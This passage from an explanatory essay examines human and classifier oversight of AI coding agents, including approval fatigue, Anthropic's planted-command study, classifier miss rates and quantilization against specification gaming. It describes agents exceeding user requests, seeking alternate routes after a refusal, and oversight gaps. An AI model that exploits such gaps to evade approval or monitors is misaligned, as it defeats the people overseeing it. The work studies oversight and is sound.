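Past a certain point, a stricter standard adds almost nothing to the score and makes a disaster possible. The best q here is 0.1, but finding it requires knowing the average hidden harm. Farquhar and colleagues object that both the fraction and the distribution are hard to choose in practice.

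Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee when only the average harm under the trusted distribution is known. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how much this depends on the kind of error. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when actions may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that this second assumption is more realistic for a fully general, autonomous task.

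Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He took recordings of people playing three simple computer games and trained quantilizers to imitate those that scored best on a flawed proxy. In one game, the real aim was to make a one-legged figure hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. An agent that maximised the proxy made the figure lean over and fall. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, when they copied the top 1 per cent of recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which was the only game to which the guarantee applied.

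*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but lowers a response's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. This should help with the unusual responses that a wide search tends to find, provided the uncertainty measure detects them. Even if it doesn't, the bound for best-of-n still holds, because every candidate comes from the original model.

The protection weakens when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each step separately, a harmful plan that needs six particular steps can become up to a million times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. Choosing among whole plans would restore the tenfold limit, but it would require a trusted distribution of complete plans.

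## Approving the actions of coding agents

The agent in Christiano's proposal predicts what its overseer would approve, whereas a coding agent often stops and asks. Suppose a developer wants a payment page for a shop's website. The agent first proposes a plan. While it works, it asks permission to run commands, open files or install software. At the end it presents the changed code, often as a *pull request*, a request to add changes to a project. The developer approves or rejects at each stage, and the effect of that decision differs from stage to stage.

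| Verdict on | What a "yes" does | What can follow from a mistaken "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Ends the planning | The agent builds the wrong thing, though a later check may catch it |
| An action | Lets the work go on | Harm can happen at once, before anyone reviews the result |
| The finished change | Ends the task | Faulty code enters the product |

Approving a plan or a finished change acts as a stopping rule because it ends a search. When a user refuses an individual action, however, the agent starts searching for another way forward. A developer who won't let an agent delete a folder may soon get a different request that would have the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, therefore recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

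Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose passwords, without leaving any trace in the code.

### What users of Claude Code approve

The largest set of figures on action approval comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company made *auto mode* the default for individual and team subscriptions. In this mode a classifier, a model that separates acceptable actions from dangerous ones, does most of the approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by reporting that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic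 suspects that many users were approving actions by reflex.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't prove this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly approves 99.9 per cent, which is more than real users did. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100 per cent. Their approval rates barely differ because nearly all the requests are safe.

The difference between actions and plans is also hard to interpret. A developer can reject a workable plan because they prefer another design, and the plan is easy to change before the agent has written any code. Few people care which command the agent uses to list the files in a folder. Users may well read plans more carefully, but they would reject more plans than actions even if they read both with equal care.

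Other figures show more directly that users wanted fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had used a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default.

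### The planted command

To measure how often people approve dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

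| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Blocking every command that either of them flagged would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

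In the acceptance formula, the testers' false acceptance rate was 86 per cent. If people approve about 97 per cent of safe requests, as Claude Code's users seem to, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. The figure is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it suggests that an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when the planted command would appear. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

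The testers also weren't working in their own codebases, so they had no data to lose and may not have known what was normal for the project. Approving the command could not cause any damage, because only the text on the screen had changed, and the testers may have guessed this from the artificial environment. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it makes the product that replaces the prompts. These limits are reasons to doubt that real developers miss exactly 86 per cent of dangerous commands, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the classifier does better than a typical user. Users' true catch rate would have to be more than six times the measured rate to match the classifier's.

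Anthropic's evidence from real use also favours auto mode but is less conclusive. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks were equally good.

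### How good the classifier is

An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

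The same account concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with how people typically respond to approval prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is making high-stakes changes to live systems.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistaken even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about 0.9 actions in every 1,000 and wrongly block about 4, so fewer than one block in five would be justified. Human reviewers learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are this common. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent mostly just has to try again, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer route.

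This makes the agent an adaptive generator, but Anthropic limits the number of attempts. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If each of three dangerous attempts had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed 30 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a blocked agent usually tries something safer or asks. But the cases that reach the user after three blocks are unusually suspicious, and the user was the worse judge in the study. Users may at least pay more attention to a rare prompt than to one that appears every minute.

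According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Most Claude Code users therefore now have to opt in to approving individual actions.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Researchers knew about this kind of decline long before coding agents existed. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, a study of hospital software, traces the idea to aviation and nuclear power. *Approval fatigue* is the equivalent for permission prompts, and it resembles the boredom that limits how many pictures a person can judge in interactive evolution.

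The closest parallel is in hospitals, where software warns staff about possible mistakes such as harmful combinations of drugs. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study can't establish that the alerts caused the difference, because it relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at a single point in time. Busier wards may produce both more alerts and more hurried decisions.

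Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much to think about, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. An overloaded developer would benefit from simpler prompts or fewer other tasks, while a desensitised one would benefit from prompts that appear only when something is unusual. Anthropic's figures fit both explanations.

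Neither can account for most of the testers' mistakes, though. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have built up, they approved about five dangerous commands in six. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, may explain more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect it with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in. If so, approving an agent's work for months could make a developer a worse judge of it, even when rested. Mitchell and colleagues base this mainly on research into other kinds of automation, and there is still little evidence on coding agents.

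In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If real users do this, they should catch more dangerous commands than the testers did.

People performed much better in an experiment by an independent researcher. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven actions.

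Several differences could explain the gap between 60 and 14 per cent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas the testers had to understand a command. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. More than a third of the requests were also unwanted, which gave participants good reason to suspect the next one. People seem able to judge an agent's actions when the requests are few, readable and often wrong. Coding agents have tended to make many requests that are hard to read and rarely wrong, and better models will make wrong requests rarer still.

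### Whether people read plans well

An experiment with everyday tasks gives reason to doubt that approval works better for plans, despite the 39 per cent rejection rate. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant that first wrote a plan for a task, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a trip, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws.

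On the published averages, the participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87 per cent of the good ones and about 87 per cent of the flawed ones, so their trust didn't indicate which plans were good. Developers reading plans for their own projects may do better, since these participants had no special training and the flawed plans looked plausible.

Letting people edit the plans improved the one with the most obvious error but made all three good plans slightly worse. In the task where the assistant tended to choose the wrong travel itinerary, the plan was sound, but letting people step in while the assistant worked raised the success rate from about 5 to about 23 per cent. Approving or rejecting the plan could not have prevented the mistake, because the assistant made it only when carrying out the plan.

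Developers often rely too much on an approved plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent, and some then judged the finished work largely by the quality of the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks, which limits the damage from any one mistake. On longer tasks, the same habit would leave a large gap between what the developer approved and what the agent did.

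### Accepting the finished change

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found little connection between how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how carefully they checked its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative, but a company clearly can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check actions carefully.

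Reviewing the code is getting harder. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce, and 51 per cent found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on passing tests as proof that code was correct, although Stroebl and colleagues had found that incorrect programs regularly pass tests.

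Rejecting a finished code change also takes more effort than rejecting a slogan. When developers ask an agent to correct one fault, it may alter other parts of the code as well, so they feel they have to review everything again. This gives a tired developer a reason to accept faults they would have refused in the first round, which ends the search sooner.

Public records suggest that people are paying less attention to finished code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For those written with AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes,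 and to 46 per cent for the others. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code or longer changes with more routine lines, so the decline is only an indirect sign of inattention. The decline affected both kinds of change, so it can't be due only to how people treat code they know an AI wrote.

AI reviewers can take over part of this work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real pull requests containing bugs that people had later confirmed. The best one found 80 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change, and 64 per cent of those that the original check had missed and that came to light only afterwards. It was worse at finding bugs that required understanding distant parts of the program. Since people and AI reviewers each catch some bugs that the other misses, it makes sense to use both.

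### Asking only about what matters

If people can't give hundreds of requests proper attention, an agent could ask less often and require more of the person each time. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed this in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (December 2023). He imagined a future in which AI systems outperform people at nearly every job and companies have strong reasons to let them make the decisions. He suggested building systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

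To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its drawbacks and benefits, not just click "OK". The system might first have to teach them the background, and even quiz them on it. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day at five seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them. In that time, they could spend four minutes on each of four important decisions.

A filter has to select the consequential actions for human review, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses. Suppose it sends the reviewer 83 per cent of dangerous actions, the share that Anthropic's classifier caught among the 52 real cases. Even a perfect reviewer would then stop only 83 per cent. But if people catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests when they see every request, they only have to catch more than about 16 per cent of those the filter sends them for the filtered system to do better.

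But fewer prompts may not make people much more careful. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for participants to decide. They blocked 54 per cent of the seven, no better than the 60 per cent in the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only 40 per cent. Its members could have banned whole types of action, such as access to private information, but 81 per cent of their rules required approval each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions referred to them. All three groups felt equally in control. The sessions were too short to show how fewer prompts would affect fatigue, but the results support Schulman's view that the person also has to understand the request.

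That requirement also slows the work most. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop approval because it slows things down, and he called his own proposal deeply flawed. He also worried that regulators would use such rules to protect jobs by forbidding AI systems to do useful work. The commercial pressure is already visible. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that business customers who adopted it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. It also says that permission prompts had been pushing engineers at one customer towards switching off all the checks. A tool that made users pass a quiz would lose many of them to competitors without that requirement.

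Developers don't want to give up every check, though. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted agents to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. More than half said they would grant more autonomy to agents whose actions have clear limits, or are easy to observe or undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in a setting that rolls back any command the approver blocks. Where rollback is possible, a person can judge what a command did instead of guessing from its text, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

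### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard its outputs, but nothing in this list requires them to approve each action in advance.

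These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The delay covers Article 14. Writing software isn't itself a high-risk use, so for most developers the article will matter for the systems they build rather than the coding agents they use.

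Being aware of a risk may not be enough to meet the aim of the law. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action with less scrutiny than other developers did. The survey can't show why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning overseers about automation bias protects them from it. An organisation could test whether its overseers resist the bias by planting harmless test requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many they catch.
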